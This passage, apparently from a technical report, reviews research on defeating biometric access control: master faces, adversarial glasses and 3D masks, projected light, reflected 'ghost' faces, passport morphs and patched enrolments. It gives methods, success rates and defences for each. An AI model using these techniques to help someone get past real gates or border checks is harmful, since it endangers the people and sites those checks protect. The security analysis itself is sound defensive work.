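The attacker also needs a photograph of the target and access to scores from the same software. A door does not normally display a score, but the software's supplier may sell the same comparison as an online service, where the attacker can collect scores without any failed attempts at the entrance. The paper does not report how often two strangers score above 0.8 or 0.99, so readers cannot tell whether either tested threshold would meet NIST's limit of one false match in 10,000.

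Kim and colleagues tested the indirect route on dating apps, which check that a user's live face matches the profile picture. They generated false profile pictures from their own selfies, and the apps gave the accounts verification badges. A liveness check had nothing to detect, because the false face was in the stored picture and a real person was in front of the camera. The researchers do not report a success rate for this test.

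The researchers discuss several defences. A service could return only "match" or "no match", but they worry that this may conflict with European rules on explaining automated decisions. It seems doubtful that such rules oblige an operator to give exact scores to anyone who submits a picture. Adding noise to the scores would also weaken the attack, but make them somewhat less accurate. A higher threshold would force the attacker to use more reference faces. By the formula above, reaching a threshold τ takes about dτ² faces, or 60 for a threshold of 0.34 and 128 for 0.5. Raising the threshold of an existing network makes it refuse many more authorised people, so the team trained a prototype for a strict threshold from the start. The attack's success rate fell by more than 80% with the same number of queries.

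This kind of impersonation still works against newer networks. Against an open-source network published in 2024, the same method succeeded in 58% to 100% of cases, depending on the photographs, the threshold and the kind of face. Attacks that try to match many people at once have been less successful against newer networks.

### Wolves

A false match rate is an average over all pairs of people, and the rates for some individuals are far from it. In 1998 Doddington and colleagues sorted the users of speaker-recognition systems into four groups, which researchers later applied to other biometrics. Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022) summarise the groups in *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*. Sheep match their own templates well and other people's poorly. Goats are hard to match even with their own templates. Lambs are easy to impersonate, and wolves are good at impersonating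 lambs.

A wolf, someone who matches unusually many other people's templates, may barely change the average false match rate. Suppose one person in 10,000 matches 20% of all templates and everyone else matches one template in 1,000. The overall false match rate is then 0.00102 instead of 0.001, a difference that a test of ordinary size would not detect. But a wolf who found a lost access card would have a one in five chance of passing the face comparison for that card. At a gate that searches 1,000 templates, he would get in every time unless very few of the people he matches worked there.

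A master face is an image designed to match as many people as possible. It is an artificial version of what biometrics researchers call a wolf, a person whom recognition systems easily mistake for others. The attacker doesn't need a photograph of the victim or even need to know who the victim is, so a master face suits someone who has found a locked phone, or who knows that a building's system has enrolled a few hundred people but not which ones.

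One picture rarely matches everybody, so the attacker prepares several. Let C(x) be the set of people whose templates picture x matches. With k attempts, he wants pictures x₁, …, xₖ that make

|C(x₁) ∪ C(x₂) ∪ … ∪ C(xₖ)|

as large as possible. This is a covering problem, and the overlaps matter. Suppose picture A matches 200 people, B matches 180 and C matches 120. If 150 of the people whom B matches also match A, then A and B together cover only 230. If A and C have no one in common, they cover 320, so C is the better partner for A although it is the weakest picture of the three. A simple strategy is to find the best single picture, remove everyone it covers from the list, and then search for the best picture for those who remain.

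### Nine faces for thousands of people

*Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* (Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf, 2021) used this strategy on one photograph of each of the 5,749 people in the LFW dataset. A program generated realistic candidate faces, a recognition network counted how many people each one matched, and a search algorithm created new candidates from the best. The search used only the match results, not gradients, but it needed access to the network for tens of thousands of trials.

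Nine pictures together matched 43.82% of the people on FaceNet and 44.15% on SphereFace, a network from 2017. On both networks, about one comparison in 1,000 between strangers would match by chance. At that rate, nine ordinary strangers would together match only about 0.9% of people. On a third network, Dlib, nine pictures matched 63.92% at the threshold its developer recommends.

The researchers measured these nine-picture results on the same people they had used to optimise the pictures. For single master faces, Shmelkin and colleagues also ran a fairer test, designing each picture on 4,038 people and trying it on 1,711 others. The best pictures from their method matched 16.60% of the new people on FaceNet, 17.60% on SphereFace and 21.56% on Dlib, almost the same as for the people used in the search.

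The make-up of LFW helped the attack, since only 22% of the people in the collection are women and the first master faces mostly looked like older men. The researchers suggest that older white men vary less in appearance than younger ones, so a single picture matches more of them. Results could be quite different in an office with a different mix of staff.

In 2023 Nazari and colleagues improved on the FaceNet figure with a white-box attack. They searched for points close to many templates, then used gradients to alter copies of a photograph of Einstein so that each copy's vector lay near one of those points. Nine altered copies covered between 57.27% and 58.5% of the same 5,749 people, again at a false match rate of one in 1,000. All nine look like the same photograph to a casual observer. With 80 copies, coverage exceeded 90%. In a separate test, ten pictures designed for 2,500 people covered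 60.22% of them and 56.9% of 2,500 others who were not used in the design.

### Why later networks resist master faces

It may seem odd that one picture can match hundreds of people who do not match each other. The geometry allows it if all the faces have a little in common. Suppose that n people's vectors have length one and that every pair has the same similarity c. The average of these vectors, scaled to length one, then has a match score of

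√((1 + (n − 1)c) / n)

with every person in the group. For 1,000 people with c = 0.1 the score is 0.32. At a threshold of 0.3 no two of these people would match each other, yet the average would match all of them. If the network spreads people out so that c = 0, the score drops to 0.03 and the average matches nobody.

Real faces are less regular than those in this example, and an attacker must still turn a vector into a picture. Shmelkin and colleagues found nine vectors that would have covered 91.63% of LFW on Dlib, but when they converted the vectors into pictures, the program recognised only two of the nine as faces, and the best covered about 2% of the people. The example does show what makes a network vulnerable, because master faces need regions crowded with different people. The training methods that developers adopted after FaceNet and SphereFace aim to push different people further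 apart.

Terhörst and colleagues took master faces that Shmelkin's group and another team had published and tested them on six networks from 2019 to 2021. They used LFW and two other collections, about 53,000 photographs in all. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, a master face matched on average between 0.01% and 0.31% of the people, compared with the 17% to 22% that Shmelkin and colleagues reported for single faces. The distribution of the master faces' match scores was close to the distribution of scores between ordinary strangers.

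The results on LFW were no better than on the other collections, although both teams had built their pictures largely from LFW. The pictures therefore failed because the networks were new, not because the people were, as one would expect from Nazari and colleagues' test on unfamiliar people. A master face is apparently specific to the network it was made for.

This is strong evidence that master faces made for an old network do not carry over to a new one. It is weaker evidence about an attacker who has the new network and makes master faces for it. Terhörst and colleagues did not test that attack, and Nazari and colleagues tested only FaceNet and left other networks to later work.

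Terhörst and colleagues estimated theoretically what such an attacker could achieve. They imagined a network that separates people perfectly, and asked how many people would fit on the sphere of possible vectors and how many of them one master face could match. On a circle, a master face can be close to at most two people who do not match each other, one on each side. As dimensions are added, the number of people who fit grows exponentially, while the number one master face can match grows only polynomially. For 512 dimensions and a false match rate of one in 1,000, by their formulas, the sphere has room for roughly 10¹⁰⁶ people, of whom one master face could match a few million. The researchers fitted these formulas to between three and ten dimensions and recommend them only as a guide to the order of magnitude.

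A few million is a negligible share of 10¹⁰⁶. But no office has a few million employees, so this is reassuring only if real people are spread over the whole sphere, and Kim and colleagues suspect that real faces fill only part of it. The measurements on the six networks are better evidence than the theory, but they cover only pictures made for other networks.

### Master fingerprints

Master fingerprints came before master faces and exploit the small sensors on phones. A phone's sensor often can't capture a whole fingertip, so the phone compares partial prints, which contain less detail and are more likely to resemble each other. Early work produced artificial sets of fingerprint features, which an attacker could not show to a sensor. Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017), in *DeepMasterPrints*, produced complete images instead. They trained a program to generate realistic fingerprints, then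 searched its outputs for those that a fingerprint matcher confused with the most people. They report much better results than earlier methods, but each search optimised a single print. No single print matches everyone, and an attacker with several attempts gains little from prints that all match the same people. *Diversity and Novelty MasterPrints* (2022) therefore proposed two ways of building a set of prints that together match many people, one of which looks for master prints that are sufficiently different from each other.

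### A cloned voice

Many voice-authentication systems pair the matcher with a countermeasure, a second classifier that checks whether a human or a machine produced the speech. An attacker impersonating a customer has to get past both. According to the University of Waterloo's *How secure are voice authentication systems really?*, five minutes of recorded speech can be enough to clone a voice convincingly, so the countermeasure is the main obstacle. Kassis and Hengartner (2023), in *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication*, attacked the countermeasure by removing or masking the traces by which it recognises artificial speech. IT Brew's *University of Waterloo team breaks voice authentication systems* (2023) reports that they tested five speaker-verification systems. Against some of the less sophisticated ones, they succeeded 99% of the time within six attempts. Against Amazon's telephone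 service, they succeeded 10% of the time with a single four-second attack and over 40% of the time in under 30 seconds, according to GlobalSpec's *Waterloo team breaks voice authentication within six tries*. The experiment is more realistic than most tests on face files because it included the check for fakes and a commercial system. However, it predates the voice-cloning programs and countermeasures of 2026, so its percentages may now be too high or too low.

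### What the file experiments leave out

The master-face results depend on a lenient threshold, with a false match rate of one in 1,000, ten times what NIST's guidelines allow. When Terhörst and colleagues tightened the threshold to a rate of one in 10,000, the published master faces matched at most 0.12% of the people in any of their tests. Neither Shmelkin and colleagues nor Nazari and colleagues report coverage for the older networks at the stricter threshold, but it would presumably be lower too.

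A limit on attempts hinders some of these attacks more than others. Nine master faces fit within almost any limit. The 80 pictures that covered 90% of LFW would exceed NIST's maximum of 50 consecutive failures, though not the 100 it allows where there is an adequate liveness check. For the voice attack, a 99% success rate within six attempts corresponds to about 54% for a single attempt, if the attempts are independent. A limit of three would then still let the attacker in 90% of the time. If a single attempt succeeded only 10% of the time, the same limit would let the attacker in about 27% of the time. A limit does little against Kim and colleagues' method, which makes its queries elsewhere and needs only one picture for the real attempt.

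The face files also did not have to pass for a living person. Shmelkin and colleagues suggest that an attacker could animate a master face to get past a liveness check, but they leave this to future research.

In these experiments, the network received each file exactly as the researchers had calculated it. An attacker has the same advantage if he can upload a picture to an online identity check or feed one into the system in place of the camera's image. At a gate, he has to print the picture, show it on a screen or wear it, and the camera then records it at a new angle and in different light. A change of one grey level per pixel would hardly survive this. Nazari and colleagues required only that their pictures pass a face detector, and they name printed versions as a next step. To fool a camera, an attacker needs changes that are large enough for it to record and that still work when he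 moves his head.

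## Experiments in front of a camera

In a physical attack, the attacker changes something the camera will photograph, such as his face, the light on it, or an object he wears or holds up. Experiments with real cameras resemble an attack at a door more closely than tests on image files do. But they are much slower, because someone has to make each object and stand in front of the lens, so most involve a few dozen people at most.

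### From the object to the image

The attacker first has to turn a calculated pattern into a physical one. Printers and projectors can reproduce only some colours and limited detail, and a projector can add light to a face but cannot darken it. Accessories such as glasses cover only a small part of the face, so the change there has to be stronger. Li, Khalil and colleagues (2020) showed this effect on a digital photograph in *Measurement-driven Security Analysis of Imperceptible Impersonation Attacks*. When they changed only the left half of the picture, or only the top left quarter, they needed a clearly visible pattern to reach the same target.

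The camera then alters the pattern again. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026), a survey of ways to hide identity in face images, lists lens distortion, sensor noise, colour reconstruction, white balance and compression as sources of these changes. It reports that patterns designed without regard to these steps lose much of their effect in realistic photographs, and suggests that noise-removing software may treat a pattern as noise and erase it. When Li and colleagues applied three standard noise filters to 100 altered files, the network still identified all of them as the target, but those files had never passed through a camera.

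The attacker also has to allow for his own movements and for the light at the door. He can't adjust a printed pattern once he is standing there. Finally, he rarely has the photograph the operator used to make the target's template, so he has to design a pattern that will match the template while working from another photograph, perhaps one from social media.

### Averaging over poses and lighting

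For an attack on a file, the attacker looks for the change that gives one picture the highest match score. For an attack on a camera, he can look for a single change that gives a high average score over many versions of the picture. Nguyen, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, give a formula for this which, written with a match score instead of a distance, is

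maximise w₁S(FM(T₁(x) + δ), t) + … + wₖS(FM(Tₖ(x) + δ), t), subject to a limit on the size of δ.

Here x is the attacker's photograph and t is the target's template. T₁ to Tₖ are variations such as a shift, a rotation or a change of size. The change δ is the same in every term, and the weights w₁ to wₖ add up to 1.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the attacker considers three head positions. Pattern A scores 0.9 when he looks straight ahead but 0.2 and 0.1 when he turns to either side. Pattern B scores 0.55 in all three positions. An attacker who tests only the first position chooses A, but one who averages all three chooses B, because A averages 0.40 and B averages 0.55. A high average does not guarantee a match in every position, however. A pattern that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 averages 0.63, more than B, but fails in the third position. This failure matters at a gate that takes a single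 picture, but hardly matters at one that keeps taking pictures until one of them matches.

The variations in this formula move the face but not the pattern, which suits light from a fixed projector. Glasses move with the head, so their formula has to apply each variation to the face and the pattern together.

Making an attack work despite variations in the picture takes a great deal of computation or many queries. In a simulation, Cao and colleagues searched for coloured lighting that would make a liveness check accept a photograph as a living person. When the search ignored variations, it took 76 queries on average, and the lighting it found still worked on 53% of randomly varied pictures. Including variations in the search raised the success rate to 87% but took about 24,300 queries. Four rival methods found no lighting that worked when variations were included.

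Nguyen and colleagues wanted to calculate patterns quickly enough to use on the spot, so they averaged the varied pictures into one and fitted the pattern to that picture and the original. This replaces many calculations with two, but the result is less reliable because the score of an averaged picture differs from the average of the individual pictures' scores.

Making a change work across several photographs also requires a larger change. Li and colleagues tested this on digital image files, using a network that assigns every photograph to one of 2,622 celebrities. They repeatedly drew 100 of these people at random and altered photographs of one person to make the network identify them as another. They limited the typical change per pixel to two grey levels, and found that people easily notice larger changes. A change that had to work on only one photograph of the attacker succeeded for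 39.9% of the pairs. The rate fell to 2.28% when the same change had to work on two photographs, and to 0.6% with three.

The low rates result as much from the limit on the change as from the variation. For one pair of celebrities, the researchers report that without a limit, the attack needed a change of 1.75 grey levels for one photograph, 3.60 for two and 7.89 for three. An attacker who does not mind a visible pattern can therefore succeed with all three, but a camera can take far more than three images of a moving head.

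### Glasses and masks

*Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) introduced eyeglass frames printed with a pattern that makes a face-recognition network mistake the wearer for someone else or fail to recognise him. The researchers wanted a change that bystanders would see but not find suspicious. Wei and colleagues credit the paper with starting research on physical attacks against face recognition. Later researchers tried hats, make-up, bandages and, during the COVID-19 pandemic, face masks, partly because glasses leave little room for a pattern.

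The wearers did not need to resemble their targets. Motherboard reported that one of the researchers, a white man, passed for the actress Milla Jovovich, and that a colleague, a South Asian woman, passed for a Middle Eastern man. These two cases show that impersonation across sex is possible, but they are too few to estimate a success rate for wearers in general. *Accessorize to a Crime* concentrates on white-box attacks, in which the researchers could fit the frames to the network. Motherboard also reported a 90% success rate in "fooling" Face++, a commercial service. "Fooling" can mean either impersonation or concealment, so the figure is not necessarily a rate of false acceptances.

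Flat patterns lack the depth of a real face, which liveness checks can exploit. *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (2023) describes 3D-printed pieces with a calculated shape and surface pattern, which volunteers wore on their faces. Wei and colleagues explain that the team searched among the few numbers a standard model uses to describe human faces, instead of adjusting every point of the surface separately, so that the result stayed close to a plausible face. This also made the search faster, and the pieces worked better on networks they weren't designed for.

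The researchers tested 50 attacker-target pairs against commercial recognition services and commercial liveness checks. They report either average match scores or numbers of passes. An average score does not show how many pairs would have got in. If half the pairs score 0.9 and half score 0.3, the average of 0.6 exceeds a threshold of 0.5, but only half the pairs pass.

This work comes closest to an attack on a real door. The paper reports successful impersonation on two recognition services, one phone and one automated access-control system, while the survey by Wei and colleagues lists two phones and two access-control systems. On either count, a complete commercial device, with its own camera and defences, accepted someone wearing another person's features. Testing one or two devices of each kind cannot show how many commercial products would do the same.

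### Light on a live face

Nguyen and colleagues projected patterns of light onto the faces of 50 people. They had full access to two open networks, FaceNet and SphereFace. They did not have such access to a commercial system, so they tested it with patterns calculated on FaceNet. An attempt succeeded if the match score reached a threshold at which one in 10,000 comparisons between strangers produces a match, the highest rate NIST's guidelines allow.

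| Target | People | Attempts | Successes on FaceNet | Successes on SphereFace | Successes on the commercial system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One celebrity, the same for everyone | 25 | 25 | 23 | 21 | 15 |
| One of three celebrities | 15 | 15 | 14 | 12 | not tested |
| The five most similar faces in LFW | 10 | 50 | 44 | 39 | not tested |

Fifteen successes in 25 attempts are compatible with a true success rate between about 39% and 79%. This range accounts only for differences between attackers. All 25 people imitated the same man, the comedian Rowan Atkinson, so the result on the commercial system could be quite different for another target.

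The researchers recorded each person for about 30 seconds, asked them to move their heads naturally, and counted the attempt as a success if any image reached the threshold. This rule favours the attacker. If each image independently had a 1% chance of matching and the software compared 300 of them, at least one would match in 95% of attempts. Successive images of one face are far from independent, so the real effect is smaller, but a gate that decides on a single image would still admit fewer of these attackers.

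The commercial system accepted 15 people, more than chance would explain. At a rate of one false match in 10,000, 25 people with 300 images each would produce an average of less than one match in total.

That result also seems to conflict with a test by Li and colleagues, who gave 10,000 altered files to a second network. It misclassified most of them, but none as the intended target. The results probably differ because Li and colleagues allowed only changes that a person would hardly notice and gave each file one chance, whereas the projected patterns were bright enough to see and each attacker had half a minute.

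The attacks failed when the pattern hid too much of the face for the software to detect it, when other light in the room washed out the projection, when the person turned too far, or when the projector was out of focus. The researchers worked in a room with fixed lighting and assumed that an attacker knows the lighting at the door. They did not test a liveness check, but they suspect that checks designed to detect photographs and masks would do badly against changing light on a real face. That is plausible because the face is alive, but developers could also train a check to reject unnatural light.

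### A photograph under coloured light

Cao and colleagues tested a sequence of liveness check, quality check and matcher. Their attack, AdvColor, uses a printed photograph of the target under coloured light. The liveness check wrongly classifies the print as a living person, while the matcher correctly matches the photograph to the target.

The liveness check, an open network, accepted 7% of the prints under ordinary light and 96% under coloured light with the most favourable arrangement of lamp, print and camera. The researchers report an 88% success rate for the whole sequence, but by their definition this is a share of the pictures that had already passed the first two checks. If so, the rate for all three stages would be at most 96% of 88%, or about 84%.

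A real attacker would struggle to make tens of thousands of queries at a door, but might not need to. The searches for different photographs often ended at similar colours, and the researchers tried three of these on new pictures without searching again. The best colour achieved 87% for the whole sequence in one arrangement and 42% when the camera was to the side of the print.

Success rates were much lower on commercial products. The team took 500 photographs under randomly chosen colours and submitted them to two companies' liveness checks. The first accepted 53 of the pictures (10.6%) and the second accepted 16 (3.2%). The first company required the picture to include the area around the face, so the edges of the paper showed. The second company's software often rejected pictures in coloured light before the liveness check examined them.

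These percentages show how much a simple requirement outside the neural network, such as a wider picture, can reduce the success rate of an attack that works nearly every time in the laboratory. They are not a fair measure of what a determined attacker could achieve, because the researchers could not search for the best colours on the commercial systems, and they do not cover the match that would have to follow. Even this test of a whole sequence did not include an actual gate, since the team took all the pictures with a phone on a tripod and sent them to a computer afterwards.

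### Does the attack have to be invisible?

Most research on evasion attacks requires changes to the input to be imperceptible to people. Li and colleagues apply this requirement to access-controlled doors. They concede that an attacker who can change his picture without limit can impersonate anyone, but argue that he would look strange to people nearby. On this view, the 0.6% success rate with three photographs is good news for the operator.

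Cao and colleagues argue that a cheap, conspicuous attack that anyone can learn may be more dangerous than an elaborate invisible one, because many access gates are unattended and an attacker gains nothing by hiding his method when nobody is watching. To support this, they surveyed 40 people who work in industry, recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks. Of these, 98% thought visible attacks were easier to carry out in practice, 78% thought they were more harmful, and half said customers had already reported problems with them.

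The survey is weak evidence of how often such attacks happen. It had few respondents, all anonymous, and the questionnaire included the researchers' own attack and its success rates. The "problem" a customer reports may also be anything from a break-in to a test by a curious employee.

The argument does not depend on the survey, and it is convincing for an unattended gate. A limit on visible changes models a human observer, so results obtained under that limit understate what an attacker can do when no one is watching. In Li and colleagues' results, for example, one attacker almost never succeeded with a change of two grey levels, but a change of about eight worked on all three photographs of that attacker.

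Software may detect a change that no person sees. The commercial products rejected most of the coloured pictures because of the strange light and the visible paper. A guard who reviews the video after a theft can easily spot a man who held up a photograph, but might mistake someone in patterned glasses for an ordinary visitor. The operator would learn of the false acceptance only afterwards, but might be able to identify the intruder.

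Where a guard is present, an attack should be judged by whether the attacker looks suspicious, as Sharif and colleagues intended with their glasses. Suspicion is difficult to measure. Wei and colleagues note that researchers mostly argue that their accessories are inconspicuous without testing the claim, or rely on substitutes such as the size of the altered area. Size can be a poor substitute because a small sticker on the forehead may attract more attention than a large scarf.

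### A reflected face

Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, overlaid an image of the target's face on the attacker's in front of a camera. They used the illusion with which 19th-century stage magicians made ghosts appear, by reflecting a hidden, brightly lit actor in a sheet of glass. The attacker needs only a picture of the target, with no knowledge of the network and no pattern to calculate.

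The researchers used photographs of 100 people instead of live attackers. They displayed the photographs on a laptop screen, reflected other people's faces over them and filmed the result with a phone. They then used five open networks to compare 8,482 frames with the stored photographs at two lenient thresholds (false match rates of 5% and 1%). The table shows how often a network accepted a frame as the chosen target, and how often it accepted one as a third person who appeared in neither picture.

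| Network | Chosen target, 5% | Third person, 5% | Chosen target, 1% | Third person, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 0.47% | 0.08% | 0% | 0.04% |
| AdaFace | 8.35% | 0% | 5.52% | 0% |
| buffalo_l | 9.30% | 0% | 7.26% | 0% |
| VGG-Face | 6.07% | 20.35% | 2.84% | 0.38% |
| ArcFace | 6.73% | 25.34% | 0% | 13.46% |

The paper's highest impersonation rate, 32.75%, was for ArcFace at the 5% threshold, but most of those matches were with someone other than the attacker's chosen target. At that threshold, an average stranger would match about five of 100 people without any illusion, so these matches are weak evidence that the attack works. No network accepted more than 9.30% of the frames as the chosen target.

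The share of frames accepted understates the risk at a gate that keeps checking frames until one matches, because the count includes faint reflections as well as strong ones and an attacker needs only one accepted frame. On buffalo_l at the stricter threshold, 27 of the 100 videos contained at least one accepted frame, and all the accepted frames matched the chosen target. Even this threshold allows 100 times as many false matches as NIST's guidelines do. Fitzsimmons and Czajka suggest that a stronger reflection might overcome a stricter threshold, but producing one would require different equipment from theirs.

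They also report that the illusion gets past liveness checks, but every frame showed a photograph on a laptop screen, which a working check should have rejected. The three checks accepted as live between 79.5% and 94.5% of the frames with the illusion at full strength, and between 89.75% and 95% of the frames without any reflection. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the illusion would defeat a check that recognises screens, or how such a check would classify a living person behind glass. The researchers believe that live subjects would not change their conclusions, but this seems doubtful for the liveness results. They also did not test cameras that measure depth with projected light.

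### Interference with the camera

An attacker can disturb the camera's electronics instead of the scene. Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, exposed a phone to radio-frequency interference that produced coloured stripes in its pictures. They again filmed a screen, this time showing photographs of 50 people, and tested six open networks and one commercial product.

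The attack mainly caused false rejections and did not target any particular identity, so it is better suited to flooding a system with false rejections than to getting the wrong person admitted. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, the commercial product wrongly rejected 22% of the comparisons between pictures of the same person, and DINOv3, a general-purpose image network, rejected all of them. Two of the stronger face-recognition networks rejected none.

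Some networks accepted a disturbed picture as a different person. For VGG-Face, this happened to 14% of the people at a false match rate of 0.1%, 30% at 1% and 96% at 5%. With 49 other people to match, the chance that an ordinary photograph matches at least one of them is about 5% at a rate of 0.1%, 39% at 1% and 92% at 5% (1 − 0.95^49). Only the 14%, or seven people, is clearly above the rate expected without interference. None of the false acceptances were targeted, and the experiment gives an attacker no way to choose whom the gate will take him for.

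### From the laboratory to a guarded entrance

The choice of targets can raise or lower these success rates. Celebrities are convenient targets because many photographs of them are available, but an attacker might not find as many of an ordinary employee. An intruder who can pass as anyone on the staff, however, may choose the easiest target. In Li and colleagues' test on files, at a limit of 1.5 grey levels, 10.4% of randomly chosen pairs succeeded, compared with 25.65% of pairs of young white men. With projected light, similarity gave no visible advantage. The success rates against the five most similar faces were 88% and 78%, slightly lower than against the single celebrity, though the samples are too small to rule out an advantage.

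Success against an open network does not reliably predict success at a particular door, because FaceNet and SphereFace are old and the researchers could fit their patterns to them. When the same experiment included a commercial system, the success rate there was lower, by about a third for the projected light and by far more for the coloured photographs. Still, 15 of 25 people got past a commercial matcher, and the 3D-printed pieces worked on at least one complete access-control device, so keeping the network secret makes these attacks harder but does not prevent them. Newer products may resist them better, but Wei and colleagues found no standard tests that compare physical attacks across systems, thresholds and lighting conditions.

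A guard hinders the conspicuous methods more than a better network does. Someone who aims a projector at his own face, stands behind a sheet of glass or holds up a portrait would have to explain himself. A guard also makes it harder to study the lighting beforehand, to spend half a minute moving one's head in front of the camera, or to come back after a failure. Glasses and make-up avoid most of these difficulties, so a guard is least likely to stop attackers who use them. None of these experiments placed a guard beside the camera, so it is unknown what share of attackers a guard would stop. That probably depends on whether the guard compares faces with the photograph on file or only watches for the green light.

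## Experiments that change the gate's stored data or its training

An attacker can prepare a false acceptance in advance, so that the gate matches an intruder's ordinary face and a guard beside the camera has nothing to notice. An evasion attack alters the photograph x in the match score S(FM(x), t). An attacker who prepares in advance can instead change the template t, either by registering a misleading picture or by shifting a template that the gate updates automatically. He can also change the network FM by tampering with its training.

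This is poisoning, but it is still an attack on the gate's integrity because the attacker wants a false acceptance. It is also enrolment fraud when the attacker does it through the ordinary registration process.

### One passport for two people

A face morph is a photograph that blends the faces of two people. If an accomplice applies for a passport with a morph of himself and the intruder, the passport office issues a genuine document that both of them can use. An intruder can do this without access to the border gate or knowledge of its software, as long as he has an accomplice who is entitled to a passport and the office lets applicants supply their own photographs.

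The formula for the average of several faces, given earlier for master faces, explains why this works so well. If two people's vectors have a similarity of c, their average has a match score of √((1 + c)/2) with each of them. Even for complete strangers, with c = 0, the score is 0.71, far above the typical threshold of about 0.34 that Kim and colleagues give. Spreading different people's vectors further apart protects a network against master faces, which have to match hundreds of people, but it does little against a picture that has to match only two. Real morphs score lower than the ideal average, but they can fall well short of it and still pass the threshold.

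Tests on commercial software are consistent with this. In May 2026, Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reported NIST's results for five leading developers, whose software had become much better over seven years at recognising people in ordinary photographs but hardly any better at rejecting morphs. In 2022, Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics but measures are improving* had reported that the more accurate algorithms tended to be especially vulnerable to morphs. One possible reason is that a matcher that tolerates ten years of ageing between a passport photograph and a face also tolerates the differences between a morph and either of its sources.

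Developers have therefore built separate morph detectors. A single-image detector examines only the suspect photograph, as a passport office must when a new customer applies. A differential detector also uses a second photograph known to be genuine, such as the one a border gate takes of the traveller.

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) found that single-image detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs when set to wrongly flag one genuine photograph in 100. By August 2025, according to NIST, the best could detect up to 100% at the same false detection rate, but only if their developers had trained them on morphs from the software used to make the test morphs. On morphs from unfamiliar software, detection could fall well below 40%. The best differential detectors were more consistent and caught 72% to 90%, depending on the morphing method.

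The January 2026 edition of NIST's *FATE MORPH* evaluation compares detectors under a stricter limit of three genuine photographs flagged per 1,000, because genuine photographs vastly outnumber morphs. Suppose one of the 10,000 travellers who cross a border each day carries a morph. A detector that catches 72% of morphs and flags 1% of genuine photographs would stop about 100 honest travellers a day, or about 140 for each morph it caught. Mei Ngan, who runs the evaluation, suggests that border agencies first run detectors in the background and investigate the flagged cases afterwards.

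A detector can also weaken the gate it protects. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, note that an airport might respond to the extra false alarms by making its face matcher less strict, to keep the total number of rejected travellers tolerable. This could let in more ordinary impostors.

The morph remains in the passport, where an investigator can examine it. It may contain blurred skin or misshapen eyes and nostrils, though retouching can remove these. Other evidence is harder to remove. A mole or scar may be missing from one of the pictures, and the morph may get a lower similarity score against the traveller's face than a genuine photograph would. Neither is proof, since people age and have scars treated. NIST has also begun to test whether software can reconstruct the original faces from a morph, which might identify the accomplice.

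Ngan and Grother consider keeping morphs out of the system one of the most effective defences. A trusted employee can take the photograph in person, or a booth can send it directly to the passport office so that the applicant can't replace it. The booth needs a liveness check, because an applicant could hold a picture up to its camera. If a passport also contains fingerprints, which officials usually take in person, a border guard can compare them with the traveller's.

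Criminals already use morphs. A Slovenian official described several passengers on one flight in 2020 who had passed automated gates with morphed passports. Such customers paid €15,000 to €30,000 for the passports. A Polish border guard caught one of the passengers. As Ngan and Grother point out, all the known cases were discovered through traditional border and immigration work, so nobody knows how many morphs are in circulation.

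### An employee who enrols for others

Taking the enrolment picture on site does not help if nobody looks at the person in front of the camera. In *UniID* (2024), Wu, Cheng and colleagues had an insider enrol while wearing a printed patch on his face. Its pattern moved his template towards the vectors of his accomplices. Afterwards, he and his accomplices could all pass as the insider without any disguise.

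In one example, the gate's threshold was 0.24. Two accomplices scored 0.20 and 0.18 against the insider's normal picture, so the gate would have refused them. They scored 0.43 and 0.31 against the picture with the patch. The insider's own everyday face still scored 0.57, down from 0.66, so he would have noticed no difference.

The patch worked less often as the number of accomplices grew. In a first test on picture files, with one insider and ten randomly chosen accomplices, it worked for nine of the ten individually, for 10 of the 45 pairs and for 4 of the 120 groups of three. It failed for all 848 larger groups. A small patch evidently cannot move the insider's vector as far as the group's average. Geometry alone does not explain the failures, because an ideal average of eleven strangers would still score 0.30 with each of them.

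Wu and colleagues then chose accomplices whose vectors were close to the insider's and to each other's. They tested the attack on files against six open networks and two commercial services, and in front of a camera with 20 volunteers. They counted an attack as a success only if every accomplice matched.

| Accomplices | Six open networks, known to the attacker (files) | Face++ (files) | ArcSoft (files) | Face++ (volunteers) | ArcSoft (volunteers) |
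|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99.1% | 81% | 86% | 87% | 86% |
| Two | 87.1% | 45% | 27% | 41% | 47% |
| Three | 69.4% | 20% | 12% | at most 2% | at most 2% |

When the intruder had one accomplice, the commercial services accepted about 85% of successive camera frames. This is much more convenient for an intruder than the projected-light attack described earlier, which counted as a success if a single image matched in half a minute.

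The results for files probably overstate how well the attack works. The researchers could pick accomplices from collections of 5,749 and 10,177 people, while a real insider can choose only from the few people he trusts. People chosen for their similarity to the insider might sometimes match him without any patch, and the main results include no comparison with an ordinary enrolment. The tests with volunteers are a better guide to how a small conspiracy would perform. In those tests, the method worked well for one accomplice and less than half the time for two.

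The insider must have the right to enrol and a chance to wear a patch on his face while enrolling. Wu and colleagues surveyed 52 users of face-recognition systems, and about 85% said that nobody had supervised their enrolment. But people also enrol in payment apps and other systems where supervision is unusual, so we can't infer from this figure how often a guarded laboratory or data centre would let someone enrol wearing a patch.

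Anyone who looks at the enrolment photograph will see the patch, but if the operator keeps only the template, the stored record is a list of numbers that looks like any other template. The entry log may still help identify the insider, because it records every entry by an accomplice under the insider's name.

An employee who watches the enrolment and asks people to remove anything stuck to their faces would stop this version of the attack. Software is less effective. When Wu and colleagues tried existing patch detectors, the attack still succeeded 79% of the time with one accomplice. Raising the threshold to the strictest settings they tried on one network locked out nearly 40% of legitimate users, and some attacks still worked.

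### A template that drifts

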